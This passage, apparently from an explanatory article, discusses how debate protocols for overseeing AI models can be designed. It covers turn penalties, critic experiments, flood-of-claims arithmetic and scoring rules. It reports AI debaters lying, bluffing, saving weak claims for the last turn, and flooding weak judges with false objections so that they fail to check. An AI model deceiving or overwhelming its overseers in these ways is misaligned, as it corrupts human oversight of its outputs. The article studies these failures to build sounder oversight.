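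A penalty for each turn protects the judge's attention and, unlike a fixed number of turns, doesn't reveal which turn will be the last. A debater who knows that can save its worst claims for the final turn, but with a per-turn penalty the other side might still get a chance to expose them. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always have a reason to argue as if another turn may follow.

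However, a judge who stops early can also cut off a refutation. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Judges ended a quarter of the ones they got wrong after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and another 8% as soon as they changed their minds. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both cases, which would take some of the judge's time and give the opponent a chance to reply.

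### Do extra rounds help the judge?

In several experiments, judges did as well with fewer rounds. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers still used three rounds so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second and defend itself in the third. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates.

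The most detailed comparison is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., May 2026), which used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One model proposed and defended a solution, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. Each side gave an opening speech and a rebuttal, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

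The researchers scored judges using macro-F1, which measures how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepted everything would score badly. They also examined a selection of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what the debaters had said. The table shows the gain from adding a critic and how often judges did their own checking.

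| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, full debate | Checked, openings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
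| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. The gain in the first pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions, falling to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. A developer who only wants verdicts could therefore ask for one critique and no rebuttals, which would save computing power and leave less room for a flood of claims.

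In the last two pairings, judges checked for themselves less often once a critic had spoken, and Elasky and colleagues describe them as summarising the critique as if it were testimony. The critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so five pairings can't show whether the critic's weakness or the judges' reduced checking mattered more.

A judge that only summarises critiques would be easy to mislead with a flood of objections, and a limit on turns would not prevent this. These critics seldom invented objections, but they were allowed to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues' critics did learn to bluff, and an extra rebuttal then helped the weakest judge. Rebuttals may therefore be worth keeping during training because they discourage false objections, even if they rarely change a verdict afterwards.

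### Points off for repetition and unverified evidence

Another approach is to penalize bad claims without limiting the number of claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran three-round debates between copies of GPT-4o about whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In one version of the instructions, debaters were told they would lose marks for unverified evidence, for repeating arguments and for citing the same evidence in every round. Each piece of evidence had to be a highlighted phrase of 5 to 10 words, followed by the address of its source.

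The source requirement means the opponent has less to search, because it shows where to look. The rule against repetition saves the judge from considering the same claim again, and it would penalize critics like those of Wells and colleagues, which kept repeating that a solution was incomplete. But a debater who loses marks for repeating an old claim has a reason to make a new one, so the rule could make a Gish gallop worse unless something else limits the number of claims.

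Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% in the study, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The researchers didn't compare debates with and without the deductions, and the instructions don't give the size of the deduction for each offence, which matters a great deal.

### When a flood still pays

Suppose a judge gives a debater 1 point for every claim still standing at the end and takes away p points for every claim the opponent refutes. A dishonest debater makes n false claims, and the opponent has room to refute k of them. The debater's score is

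(n − k) − kp = n − k(1 + p).

In the earlier illustration, the honest debater could refute 5 claims in 300 words. With a penalty of 3 points per refuted claim, an opponent who makes n claims scores n − 20, so flooding earns a positive score only with more than 20 claims. The original 20 claims would score exactly zero. If the opponent shortened each claim from 15 words to 12, it could fit in 25 and finish 5 points ahead, even though the honest debater had refuted every claim it answered.

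| False claims | Score with a penalty of 3 | Penalty at which the flood breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 7 |
| 100 | 80 | 19 |

No fixed penalty works against a debater who can always add more claims, so the judge also needs a cap on claims, in this case at most 20. A cap of 5 would be safer, because the opponent could then answer every claim.

A cap on claims requires someone to count them, and a debater can pack several into one sentence, for example by saying that radiometric dating fails for granite, basalt and volcanic ash. The judge can discourage this by treating a claim as refuted if any part of it is false, which makes the packed claims joint supports. A cap also restricts an honest debater who has 20 good pieces of evidence, although the debater could make one claim about what they show together and let the opponent challenge it. And a cap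 does little to help the opponent find flaws, because each of five claims can rest on an obfuscated argument. This is why Li and colleagues limit how sensitive an argument is to errors instead of how many claims it contains.

The judge could avoid a cap by making the penalty grow with the number of claims. If the opponent answers 5 claims drawn at random, and the result for each counts for a fifth of the speech, 40 false claims score −120 instead of 20. An honest debater with 20 claims, one of them mistaken, would average 16 points. The draw has to be random because an opponent who could choose would pick the one mistake and make the other 19 claims look equally bad. But a random draw also means the opponent can't choose false claims that are easy to refute.

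### Losing the debate on one refuted claim

The harshest penalty for a refuted claim is losing the whole debate. This penalty makes a limit on the number of claims unnecessary, because each false claim gives the opponent another chance to win.

A rule that a debater loses if any of its claims is refuted is hard on honest debaters. If each claim an honest debater makes has a 2% chance of containing an error, and its opponent finds every error, a debater who makes 10 claims loses about 18% of the time. Making only 3 claims lowers that to about 6%, so the rule encourages honest debaters to leave out useful evidence. The opponent can also raise false objections to a faultless argument, and wins if the judge accepts even one.

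Michael and colleagues chose not to tell judges to punish every exposed lie as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and lies can be hard to identify. Their judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which sometimes led to the wrong verdict. In one debate the honest side had misread the story, and in another it lied on purpose because it thought that would help. Dishonest debaters also persuaded judges that an honest opponent had lied. Exposed falsehoods by honest debaters contributed to about 8% of the wrong verdicts in human debates. The researchers expect harsh penalties to become more useful as debaters improve and make fewer mistakes.

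Penalizing failed objections would reduce the second problem. If an accepted objection earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1 point, a false objection that succeeds 5% of the time loses 0.9 points on average, while a sound one that succeeds 80% of the time gains 0.6. This works only if the debater's score matters. If only winning counts, a debater that is about to lose has no reason to hold back another false objection.

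### Choosing which arguments to hear

A judge who can take in only a few arguments can still decide well if the rules settle in advance how those arguments count. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats the design of a debate as a mathematical problem. Two debaters know the facts and want opposite decisions, and an uninformed listener has to decide from what they reveal. The aim is to find the rules most likely to produce the right decision when the length of the debate is limited.

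Their example has five facts, each of which supports one side or the other. The facts could be the results of five trials of a drug, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, where the right decision is to approve the drug if at least three are favourable. There are 32 possible combinations of results. Alice wants approval and Bob doesn't. They can reveal trials that support their side but can't misreport them, and the listener has time to hear about only two.

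If Alice speaks alone and wins by showing any two favourable trials out of five, the listener reaches the wrong conclusion in 10 of the 32 cases, those with exactly two favourable trials. Alice can pick the best two, so the listener learns little about the other three from seeing them.

The listener can do better by restricting which two trials Alice can show. Suppose both must come from the same group, with trials 1, 2 and 3 in one group and trials 4 and 5 in the other. If three trials are favourable, at least two of them are in the same group, so Alice never loses a case she should win. She wins wrongly only when exactly two trials are favourable and both are in the same group, so the listener errs in 4 cases instead of 10. Alice still shows two trials, so the improvement comes entirely from the rule about which two she can show.

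Letting Bob reply can reduce the errors further. Alice names one favourable trial, and Bob wins only if he can then name an unfavourable one from a list fixed in advance.

| Trial Alice names | Trials Bob may answer with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The listener now errs in only 3 of the 32 cases. Alice wrongly wins two of them, when only trials 1 and 2 or only trials 3 and 4 are favourable. In the third, trials 1, 3 and 5 are favourable, but Alice wrongly loses because Bob can answer whichever one she names.

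Under this rule, a reply can be true and still lose. If Alice names trial 1 and Bob answers with trial 4, the listener can infer that trial 2 was favourable, since Bob would otherwise have used it. The inference is sound because Bob had room for one reply and knew which ones would count. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, similarly start from the observation that people in a debate often mean more than they literally say. The concession rule applies this kind of inference to every silence, however little room the debater had.

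The listener must announce the rule beforehand and keep to it. The example also excludes the main danger of a Gish gallop, since neither side can make false claims. If Alice could misreport results, the listener might require a list of three favourable trials from her and check one. With fewer than three favourable trials, she would have to lie about at least one. If Bob knows the results, he can point to a false entry, and a single check always leads to the right decision. If he doesn't, and the listener has to check an entry at random, Alice can lie and hope the listener picks a true one. The listener then approves the drug wrongly in about 26% of cases. When two trials really are favourable, the lie escapes the check two times out of three, so only a penalty more than twice as large as the prize for winning would deter her. An honest Alice who had misread one of the results would risk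 the same penalty.
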